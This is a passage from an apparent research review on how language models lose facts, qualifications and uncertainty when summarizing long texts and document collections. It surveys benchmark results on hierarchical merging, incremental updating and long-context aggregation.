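Here S is the summary, X the original source, X′ the altered source, and ℓ the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the summary given the source. In one example, the original source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well, and the altered source says two thirds. This change should make a summary that repeats "nearly three quarters" much less probable but hardly affect one that says only "a large share", so a small Δ is a sign of omission.

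They tested this with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary covers a fact and the other omits it. With one altered source per fact, AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779, and averaging over several raised it to 0.764 to 0.825. The best other method they tried reached 0.640. When they shuffled the alterations so that each summary got one meant for a different fact, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the signal depends on changing the right fact.

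But the signal also depends on the wording. A good detector should respond when the meaning of the source changes and ignore a harmless paraphrase. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of paraphrases, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The closest comparison is the 0.713 to 0.779 for single alterations, although four pairs dropped out because they had no usable paraphrase. Much of the original signal probably came from summaries that reuse the source's words. This is a serious weakness for overviews, which may retain little of the original wording after several rounds of merging.

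With one of the models, the unadjusted method did better on quantities (0.888) than on qualifications (0.766). Each group had fewer than 25 pairs, but this ranking is plausible because a missing number is easier to detect than a weakened condition.

### Telling readers what they can recover

Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that AI tools for reading scientific literature should report how much they removed and whether a reader can recover it. They express the value of a summary of length L as

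V(L) = R(L) × U(L) ÷ C(L)

where R is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, U is whether the text is usable at all, and C is the attention it costs to read. Shortening a summary raises its value at first because C falls. Below some length the text loses the conditions that make its claims valid, and U collapses. That length depends on the reader's question. A summary may be good enough for deciding whether to read a paper and far too short for writing a clinical guideline, and Spitale and Germani worry most about summaries made for the first purpose and later used for the second. They acknowledge that this is a prediction, as nobody has yet tracked a machine-made summary from one use to another.

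Source links let a tool compress further before this happens, because the reader can look up the missing context. Spitale and Germani therefore propose that tools report three figures. "Coverage" is the share of claims that have a link, not the share of important facts that the summary includes. "Depth" is the effort needed to get from a claim to its evidence, which is small if the link leads to the exact passage and large if it leads to a forty-page report. "Warrant" is whether the linked source supports the claim. If six of a summary's eight claims have links and four of those six links support their claims, coverage is 75 percent and warrant is 67 percent.

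Current tools seem to be weakest at citing sources that support their claims. In an evaluation of 14 models working as research agents, cited by Spitale and Germani, over 94 percent of links worked and over 80 percent led to a source on the right topic, but the sources supported only 39 to 77 percent of the sentences citing them.

None of the three figures measures how much the tool removed, although that measurement is also part of the proposal. In the ten-fact example, all seven supported claims could link to the right passages, and the five missing facts would still have no links. Links are more useful for finding lost qualifiers. If an overview states that the backup pump starts by itself, a reader who follows the link will find "provided the control unit has power" in the source sentence.

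## Experiments on books and other long single texts

Novels are a good test of recursive summarization because they are long and their parts depend on each other. Famous novels are less suitable because models' training data contains the books and published summaries of them. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 25 classics both from the full text and from memory. The models did relatively better from memory on poetry, plays, and long or complex books. A good summary of a classic is therefore weak evidence that a model can summarize a text it has never encountered, such as the documents of a private system. Most researchers now choose recent books for this reason.

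### Merging compared with updating

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used 100 books less than a year old, averaging 190,000 tokens. GPT-4, whose context window then held about 8,000 tokens, summarized each book once by hierarchical merging and once by incremental updating. Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries, but not the books, and marked every passage that confused them. They marked 353 passages in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. On review, annotators agreed with about 80 percent of the marks.

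The researchers sorted the marks into eight types of coherence error. The figures are errors per 100 sentences.

| Type of error | What confused the reader | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place lacks explanation | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 1.6 | 2.2 |
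| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Inconsistency | Statements contradict each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | The grammar is wrong or the wording ambiguous | 0.7 | 0.8 |

More than half of the errors were omissions, all of which left a noticeable gap in the summary. Someone who hasn't read the book can't notice a missing subplot that the summary never hints at, or a false statement that fits the story. The experiment therefore measured the summaries' coherence, not their faithfulness or coverage.

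Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 do the proofreaders' job and scored each summary by its percentage of sentences without errors. When they cut the books into chunks of 2,048 tokens, merging beat updating by 7 to 17 points for all four models that could do both. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, however, Claude 2 scored 90.9 with updating and 90.3 with merging. At that size, an average book needs three chunks instead of 93, so updating's lower scores with small chunks were probably due mostly to the number of revisions.

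With the larger chunks, Claude 2's summary of a novel about several generations of a family left out the first generation's entire story and concentrated on the end of the book. This score can't detect that drawback of larger chunks.

The proofreaders also compared GPT-4's two summaries of each book. For level of detail, they preferred the updated summary in 83 percent of cases and the merged one in 11 percent. They preferred the merged summary for structure, by 59 to 35 percent, and overall, by only 54 to 44 percent. The extra detail might be worth some confusion in a system overview, but the proofreaders could not tell whether the details were true.

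### What readers of the books found

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured faithfulness by hiring 14 people who had already read at least one recent novel for pleasure. Together they had read 26 books from 2023 and 2024, averaging 121,000 tokens. Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged each claim and supported their judgment with quotations where they could. Each book took about 11 hours and cost $200.

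All five models date from early 2024 or before. The last column gives the share of summaries for which readers complained of important omissions.

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful claims | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 80.8% |
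| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 65.4% |

Claude 3 Opus could read most of these books in one chunk, so its lead may come from avoiding merging as well as from being a better model. But GPT-4 Turbo did no better with large chunks than GPT-4 did with small ones. Only five of the 130 summaries were faithful in every claim.

Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39 percent misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, such as by calling a marriage a brief affair. Another 32 percent were about events, 11 percent about causes and effects, 11 percent about high-level features such as narrative structure, and 8 percent about characters' inner thoughts. Half of the claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, because no passage plainly contradicted them. A source link is less helpful for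 such claims, since the evidence may be spread over the whole book.

The researchers sorted the omissions into characters, events, details, relationships and themes. Depending on the model, 33 to 65 percent of summaries lacked key events and 17 to 39 percent lacked significant details. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out a crucial character in 23 percent of their summaries. These figures come from general comments rather than a systematic search, so they may be too low. Readers also found that at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries overemphasized the ending. Most of the models confused characters with people named in the back pages, such as the dedication. Standard notices and author lists in technical documents could cause similar errors.

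Automatic checking worked poorly. Kim and colleagues measured how well models found the 69 unfaithful claims among 723 claims from seven of the books. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful claims that the model flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Checker | Evidence it received | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Entire book | 0.58 |
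| GPT-4 Turbo | Entire book | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by the readers | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Passages found by keyword search | 0.25 |

Newer models may do much better, but the need for context may remain. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with the readers' own quotations than with the entire book, apparently because the short quotations lacked context. A source link should therefore show the quoted sentence within the surrounding text.

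None of this shows at which step an error entered. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, therefore produced new hierarchical summaries of 22 of these books and saved every intermediate summary. Their tool first looks for support for a claim in the texts that the model merged to write the final summary, then works down level by level to the book itself. If a second-level summary supports the claim but the text below it does not, the error probably entered when the model wrote that summary. The checking model identifies evidence by sentence number, and the program discards numbers that don't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation. The tool detected hallucinations better than the other methods they tested. Builders of system overviews could use the same approach if they keep the intermediate summaries.

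### Where in a text the errors fall

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether models summarize some parts of a text more faithfully than others. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, summarized five-section scientific papers. An automatic checker, MiniCheck, matched each summary sentence to the section that best supported it and judged whether the sentence was faithful. Sentences about the middle sections were generally less faithful than those about the beginning or end.

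This evidence is weaker than it appears. MiniCheck averaged only 63 percent balanced accuracy against human labels, where guessing gives 50. When the most important sections were moved to the middle, GPT-4o's score rose slightly, from 91.3 to 92.2 on one collection of papers and from 91.3 to 93.4 on the other. Order mattered more for collections of separate documents. In one with 100 documents per summary, the score was 62.7 with the most important documents first and 84.6 with them last.

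Wan and colleagues also tried hierarchical merging and incremental updating with GPT-4o. Both methods gave less faithful summaries than a single prompt on all five datasets. With updating, the model tended either to keep its existing summary or to switch to the newest section, so the summary sometimes left out the middle of the text. But the texts averaged only about 800 to 7,600 words, depending on the dataset. GPT-4o could read them whole, so splitting them removed context without solving a length problem. The researchers also had not carefully tuned their prompts.

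Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that merging can help when the output is long. They worked with texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and four small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. The longer summaries were up to 30 percent of the source's length. They divided each one into five equal parts and scored how strongly the source supported the facts in each part. For Llama's summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, the scores from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Scores for Qwen and GPT-4o mini declined similarly, but Mistral's did not.

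Human-written news summaries dipped in the middle but recovered by the end, which suggests that the decline isn't just a result of summaries putting the most important material first. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model near the end of a long output relies more on what it has already written than on the source. They found that attention weights shifted toward the generated text as the output grew in most of the models, but not in Mistral. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the shift causes the errors.

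When Llama summarized 7,000-token articles in chunks and merged the results, the score for the last part rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and the average over all five parts rose from 0.72 to 0.77. The contrast with Wan and colleagues' result may reflect the weaker model and the much longer summaries. It suggests that a builder who needs a long system overview should have the model write each part separately, using the sources relevant to that part.

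### Returning source text to the merge step

To reduce hallucinations in hierarchical merging, Ou and Lapata tested three ways of giving the model some of the source text at each merge. They split 151 US court cases (averaging 156,000 tokens) and 194 books (averaging 133,000) into chunks of 8,000 tokens and summarized them with two Llama 3.1 models from 2024.

- **Extract:** a separate model, trained to pick out important sentences, selects them from each chunk.
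- **Retrieve:** a keyword search uses each chunk's summary as its query and finds the passages in the chunk that match best.
- **Cite:** the model cites numbered passages as it writes each summary, and a program keeps the ones it cites most.

In each case, the selected text could either accompany the summaries in the merge or replace them. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model. "Key facts" is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the facts in the final summary match those in an expert's summary. "Source support" is an automatic score for how well the final summary agrees with the original text.

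| What the model received | Key facts, cases | Source support, cases | Key facts, books | Source support, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in a single pass, cut to fit | 41.5 | 77.6 | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Summaries only | 48.2 | 76.3 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 49.7 | 79.0 | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 49.8 | 78.8 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 46.8 | 83.9 | 40.8 | 57.0 |
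| Extracted sentences only | 42.7 | 79.9 | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Retrieved passages only | 43.8 | 80.3 | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| Cited passages only | 40.6 | 85.8 | 21.8 | 78.4 |

Adding extracted sentences to the summaries raised the key-fact score by 1.5 points for court cases and 3.4 for books. Adding retrieved passages raised it by 1.6 points for court cases and 2.1 for books. Adding cited passages lowered the score, perhaps because the model had trouble citing accurately.

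Replacing the summaries with source text raised source support but did much worse on key facts. For books, using cited passages alone gave the highest source support and the lowest score on key facts. Ou and Lapata found that summaries made from these passages dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A summary can cover several events in the space the original text uses for one. Giving the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model four times as much retrieved text per merge recovered only part of the loss.

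Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. They found 73 percent of claims correct with both summaries and extracted sentences, 59 percent with ordinary merging, and 49 percent with extracted sentences alone. One book is too small a sample to establish the size of the differences, but the three methods ranked in the same order on the key-fact scores.

The gains may be small partly because the source text passes through the same tree. At each level, the program selects only from passages kept at the level below, so it cannot recover a passage dropped at the start. Letting the model search the complete original during every merge would remove this limit but require more computation.

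Ordinary merging also beat the single pass by about seven points on key facts in both collections. The single pass lost any text beyond the model's 128,000-token window, but that was a small part of an average book. These results and those of Wan and colleagues match the prediction of Xu and colleagues' theory that splitting hurts when the model can handle the whole text well and helps when the text is too long for that. It is unclear how long a text must be before splitting helps current models.

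### Which findings hold for newer models

Models from 2026 still fall short of human writers on long texts. Liu and colleagues tested how well five models, including GPT-5.4, summarized Chinese web novels and European Union laws, as well as shorter texts. Four automatic methods checked the summaries using only the source as evidence. The models averaged 77 to 79 percent on the novels and 78 to 80 percent on the laws, while the human summaries scored 84 and 85 percent. Because the methods also rejected about 15 percent of what professional writers had written, the six-point gap is more informative than the absolute scores. These scores also can't be compared with the 91 percent that human readers gave Claude 3 Opus.

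Length also remains a problem. Liu and colleagues divided a collection of scientific papers into thirds by length and had models rate the summaries from 1 to 5. Human summaries' lead over model summaries in informativeness grew from 0.18 points on the shortest papers to 0.54 on the longest, and their lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. Asking a model to check its draft against the source and revise it helped only a little, reducing the share of faithfulness comparisons that human summaries won from 68 to 64 percent.

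Omissions also outnumbered hallucinations in summaries by models from 2025. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 court cases of roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, most of them filed in 2025. They compared the results with summaries by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. About 67 percent of the checklist information in its summaries matched the experts', but it included only 55 percent of what the experts had. The unmatched third includes true details that the experts left out as well as hallucinations. Models handled filing dates well but often missed rarer items such as settlements and related cases. This suggests that summaries may also miss hazards, which may likewise appear in only one or two documents.

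Gemini 2.5 Pro's checklist score fell by about 10 percent from the shortest cases to the longest, and GPT-4.1's fell from 57.9 to 47.3. GPT-5's rose from 52.6 to 55.4, so performance often declines with length, but not always.

Neither team repeated the comparison between hierarchical merging and incremental updating, so the evidence that merging gives more coherent summaries still comes from 2023 models. But Dou and colleagues tested a related method, in which a model reads the documents chunk by chunk and fills in the checklist as it goes. This captured 28 percentage points more of the experts' information than the best models' summaries did, partly because a checklist can grow as long as necessary, while a summary has to stay short. The method finds only what somebody has put on the list, so it works for settlements but would miss hazards that nobody has anticipated.

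## Experiments on combining facts from many documents

A model can answer "Which notice reports that a depot lost its inventory records?" from a single passage. To answer "Did more of the notices concern inventory or passwords?", it has to decide what each notice is about, count the notices on each topic and compare the totals, and overlooking any notice can change the result. Much of a system overview consists of answers of this second kind.

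A system that finds single facts well may still combine facts poorly. In the test by Akay and colleagues, ordinary retrieval scored 69.7 out of 100 on questions about a single fact but 15.4 on questions that required sorting the documents into groups. A single pass over all the documents scored 86.6 on the first kind of question and 67.1 on the second. Combining was harder in both cases, but the gap was much larger when the model had only a few passages.

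### Summarizing one topic across many documents

Researchers have to know what a combined summary should contain before they can score it. For *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), Laban and colleagues planted the content themselves. They built one collection of news articles and one of conversations, each with 500 documents of about 750 words on five topics. Each planted fact, which they call an insight, appears in at least six documents. A model judges whether a summary covers each insight fully, partly or not at all. This measures coverage but doesn't assess anything else in the summary.

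In *From Single to Multi*, Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) used the same collections to measure how often models hallucinate. They gave sets of 2 to 10 documents to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and asked for a bulleted summary of one subtopic. A bullet point counted as hallucinated if it matched none of the planted insights on that subtopic. Average hallucination rates ranged from 20 to 45 percent for news and from 52 to 75 percent for conversations.

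For most models, the hallucination rate changed by no more than five points between 2 documents and 10. Coverage fell as the number of documents grew, so adding documents mainly increased omissions. When Belém and colleagues asked only for insights that several documents shared, which requires comparing them, the hallucination rate rose by 10.5 points for news and 4.2 for conversations.

These rates overstate how much the models invented. The researchers read more than 700 bullet points and found that most of the errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general. Such statements are not hallucinations in the sense used here if they are true to the documents.

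A better test of whether models invent content was to ask about a subtopic that the documents never discussed. The models were supposed to reply "No insights found", but GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway about 79 percent of the time, GPT-4o 44 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B, which did best, about 29 percent. The models generally made this mistake more often as the number of documents grew. A fixed template could cause the same problem, because a model asked for a section on cybersecurity risks may write one even if no component explanation mentions such risks.

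Roig (2026), of the AI company Kamiwaza, found a similar pattern in newer models whose weights anyone can download. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* used documents generated from a database, so the correct answers were known. Some questions asked about things that weren't in the documents. Qwen3 Next 80B made up answers to 7.0 percent of these questions when given 32,000 tokens of documents and 10.3 percent when given 200,000. Over the same range, GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0 to 69.5 percent. A model that is reliable on a small collection may therefore not be reliable on a larger one.

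### Counting and comparing across a whole collection

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which each step is easy and the difficulty comes from the number of steps. Half of it uses collections of short texts, such as phone messages and app reviews, each with a date and a user number. A question might be how many messages are spam, or whether spam became more common after a certain date. The texts have no labels, so the model must classify them before counting. The other half uses transcripts of a role-playing show whose fans had recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode.

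The table gives scores out of 100 by length in tokens. A count that is off by one earns 75 percent of the credit and a count off by five earns 24 percent, so the scores aren't percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Short texts, 8,000 | Short texts, 32,000 | Short texts, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
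| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

All these inputs fit in the models' context windows, yet every model did much worse on the longer ones. Misclassified texts explain little of the decline. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct labels for the short texts, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in picking out the relevant items and combining them.

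Some of the low scores reflect missing answers rather than wrong ones. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 percent of the questions about short texts, while GPT-5 attempted 83 percent. When it did answer, GPT-5.2 was right more often (53 percent against 45 percent). Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45 percent of the questions because it reached its output limit while still reasoning. In a system overview, a missing total is less dangerous than a wrong one because readers can see the gap.

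*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 models on 1,500 tasks in English and Chinese, with texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Leading models averaged more than 80 out of 100 on retrieving and ranking passages but 57.7 on grouping and counting. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since a ranking can earn partial credit while some grouping tasks require an exact answer.

It is fairer to compare two versions of the same type of task, one that depends on the whole text and one that depends on a small part of it. Chen and colleagues mostly scored both versions the same way, and models did 7.3 to 10.8 points worse on the whole-text version. They did especially badly at finding contradictions and errors and at keeping track of long dialogues, with average scores below 49. Weakness at finding contradictions matters for system overviews because two component explanations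 may disagree about the same part.

On LongBench Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the 46 models, and its score fell only slightly with length, from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. On Oolong's short texts, the same model fell from 88.1 at 8,000 tokens to 25.1 at 128,000, partly because it ran into its output limit. Another likely reason is that nearly every line of those short texts affects the answer, while many LongBench Pro tasks depend on only part of the text. A model's score on long documents is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will build an overview, unless the test requires using most of the text.

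In Roig's results, as the collection grew, accuracy fell more for combining facts from several documents than for finding facts in one. With 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93 percent of each kind of question correctly. With 200,000 tokens, it correctly answered 82 percent of the questions about one document and 61 percent of those about several.

### How the arrangement of documents affects the result

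The order of the material can matter as much as its length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens of random strings and asked them to find five consecutive strings that were already in alphabetical order. One passage contains the answer, but a model can recognize it only by comparing neighboring strings throughout the list. A harder version asked for the longest ordered run, which also required comparing candidates from different places. Other versions added eight near misses, each with one pair of strings in the wrong order. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with each model's reasoning effort set to high.

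| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an ordered run | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the run, with near misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the run, with the same near misses grouped around it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The near-zero scores understate the models' ability, because Jain and Velingker limited each response to 16,000 tokens, including reasoning, and most failures came from reaching that limit. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 solved 92 percent of the basic task. But when the list held 60,000 shorter strings instead of 26,000, with the same total number of tokens, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 percent. The number of items to check can therefore matter even when the list's length in tokens doesn't change.

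Scattered near misses also did less harm in word lists from real documents, where Opus 4.6 fell from 61 to 49 percent and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36. Grouping the near misses raised the scores there too, to 93 and 68 percent. This gives some support for sorting component explanations by subject before a model reads them, as RAPTOR does with passages, although comparing strings is very different from comparing explanations.

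*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can combine facts from real workplace files. Its eight collections, on subjects such as finance, law and health, contain 9,664 documents and 372 million tokens in total. To answer each of the 362 questions, an agent has to find the relevant files in one collection, reconcile their units and definitions, and calculate a single number. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 59.4 percent correctly, GPT-5.5 54.7 percent and GLM-5.1 50.0 percent. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers scored 82.5 percent and Gemini 60.0 percent.

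These scores are low partly because Guo and colleagues discarded every question that all three models on a panel had solved. Two models outside the panel correctly answered 92 and 95 percent of a sample of the discarded questions.

For 104 of the remaining questions, the researchers kept the questions and evidence the same but changed which other files the agent could search.

| Files available to the agent | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
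|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant collection | 54.8% | 46.2% |
| All eight collections in separate folders | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| All files in one folder | 38.5% | 37.5% |

GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy when extra files were added in their own folders, but it did when the folders were removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost accuracy both times. Builders should therefore keep the component explanations' existing structure, such as which team or subsystem each belongs to. The software that runs the agent mattered about as much. GPT-5.5 rose from 54.8 to 68.3 percent on the same questions when it ran in a different program, OpenHands.

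Guo and colleagues also found that when agents answered incorrectly, they had often skipped a necessary file, taken the wrong value from the right file, or ignored a requirement in the question. Any of these errors could cause a wrong total in an overview.

### Whether longer context windows make splitting unnecessary

Some evidence suggests that builders may be able to stop splitting their material altogether as context windows grow. Akay and colleagues' single pass scored ten points higher than their split system, and Claude Opus 4.8 made few mistakes when it had all 500,000 tokens of web addresses in its context.

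The advantage of a single pass also depended on the type of question. When Akay and colleagues asked for comparisons, such as which company reported the highest figure, the split system scored 42.2 and the single pass 42.7. Each agent could extract the figure from its own document without information from the others. On questions that required a chain of reasoning across documents, the split system scored 44.1 and the single pass 60.9. The agents couldn't read each other's findings, so none could use a fact from one document to decide what to look for in another. There were only 15 comparison questions and 11 reasoning questions, but the results fit the theory that splitting hurts most when the parts depend on each other.

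Longer context windows don't solve the whole problem, however. Even the smallest AGORA collection has 22 million tokens, too many for a one-million-token window. Scores on Oolong also fell well before the input filled the models' context windows.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) propose storing the full text outside the model's context window and at first giving the model only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. The code stores the results and can count, sort or compare them. The model can return to the original text at any time, which ordinary hierarchical merging does not allow.

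Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on individual pieces. They used 50 Oolong questions and a harder set of 20 they call Oolong-Pairs, which requires checking nearly every pair of entries. They also asked questions that each required facts from several documents in a set of 1,000.

| Method | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | Oolong-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens |
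|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 44.0 | 0.1 | Too long |
| Compaction | 46.0 | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Code without calls to another model | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Code with calls to another model | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 |

The Oolong-Pairs result is the strongest evidence against relying on longer context windows. The text filled only about an eighth of GPT-5's window, but the model scored almost zero in a single pass. The task was hard because of the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of entries. A collection of 4,096 component explanations has about 8.4 million pairs, any of which may create a danger.

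Code alone accounted for most of the improvement on pairs. On the ordinary Oolong questions, code alone did worse than a single pass, and the score improved only when the code could also call a model. This is presumably because a program can count labels but can't easily determine what a text is about. The results support having a model classify the texts and an ordinary program compute the totals.

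The comparison with compaction is less fair than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the compacted summaries. The recursive method also cost $0.43 per question on Oolong, about three times the $0.14 for a single pass. In all these tests, the system was given the question before it began reading, an advantage that a builder looking for unknown hazards lacks.

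It is also unclear how many levels of recursion help. Zhang and colleagues raised the Oolong-Pairs score from 58.0 to 76.0 by letting the called models make their own calls, up to three levels deep. But Wang (2026) repeated part of the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 in *Think, But Don't Overthink* and found that a second level reduced accuracy. Even one level worsened results on simple retrieval, and in one case extra recursion raised the running time from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

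## Experiments on the loss of qualifications and conditions

Suppose that an auditor writes this finding about a group of storage depots:

> At the three depots visited, the system probably records transfers correctly, provided that staff enter them on the same day.

The sentence contains a scope limit, a condition and an expression of doubt. A summary can omit any one of these qualifiers and keep everything else.

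| Lost qualifier | Sentence in the summary | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system probably records transfers correctly, provided that staff enter them on the same day. | The finding covers every depot. |
| Condition | At the three depots visited, the system probably records transfers correctly. | Late entries do no harm. |
| Doubt | At the three depots visited, the system records transfers correctly, provided that staff enter them on the same day. | The auditor is certain. |

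If all three disappear, the summary reads "The system records transfers correctly," which a lenient checker would still accept.

### Scope in summaries of scientific research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models widen the scope of a conclusion. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. They coded a text as "generalized" if at least one of its claims about results took any of three forms:

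- a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective" (linguists call this a generic)
- a statement in the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to act

They coded all other texts as "restricted". They checked only whether the summary generalized more broadly than the original, not whether the generalization was justified.

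The table shows the percentage of texts with a generalized conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. The last column gives results for a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The researchers tried this prompt with only some models.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
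| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalized conclusion, and it made the problem worse for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. Another possible explanation is summary length. A summary counted as generalized if it contained even one generalized claim, so if the request produced longer summaries, they would have had more chances to include one.

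The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert ones. University press releases might generalize more often than these summaries, which experts wrote for other experts.

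Some of the changes counted in the coding are harmless. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more premature heartbeats, and the model wrote that it "does not". Others would matter to a doctor. A trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

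Technical documentation is already mostly in the present tense, so a change of tense would rarely matter in a system overview. The most common change in the study, from a statement about a specific group or quantity to a generic, is more worrying. In an overview, "12 of the 40 valves stick" could become "the valves stick", or "the 12 valves tested work" could become "the valves work".

A later survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests a possible cause of the lost qualifications. Models rated generic scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did, so they may be less likely to include the qualifiers that a careful author adds. The survey did not test whether this leads them to write broader summaries.

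### Doubt in medical summaries

Newer models also lose expressions of doubt. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether summaries of clinical notes preserve uncertainty about a diagnosis. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned 50 percent of the relevant items and kept the original degree of uncertainty for 46 percent of the items it mentioned. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 55 percent and kept the uncertainty for 43 percent of those. When the models changed the degree of uncertainty, they almost always turned a possibility into a definite statement.

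More guarded instructions raised preservation to 63 percent for both models and led them to mention more of the items. This improvement differs from what Peters and Chin-Yee found, perhaps because the models were newer or the instructions were different. The models still misstated the uncertainty of more than a third of the items they mentioned.

Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, is not a dependable remedy either. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero, because the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at zero than at 0.7. But *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that always choosing the most probable next word, as a model does at a temperature of zero, made models overstate certainty more often. The two studies measured different things, and both results could hold if the most probable wording tends to be narrow in scope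 but confident in tone.

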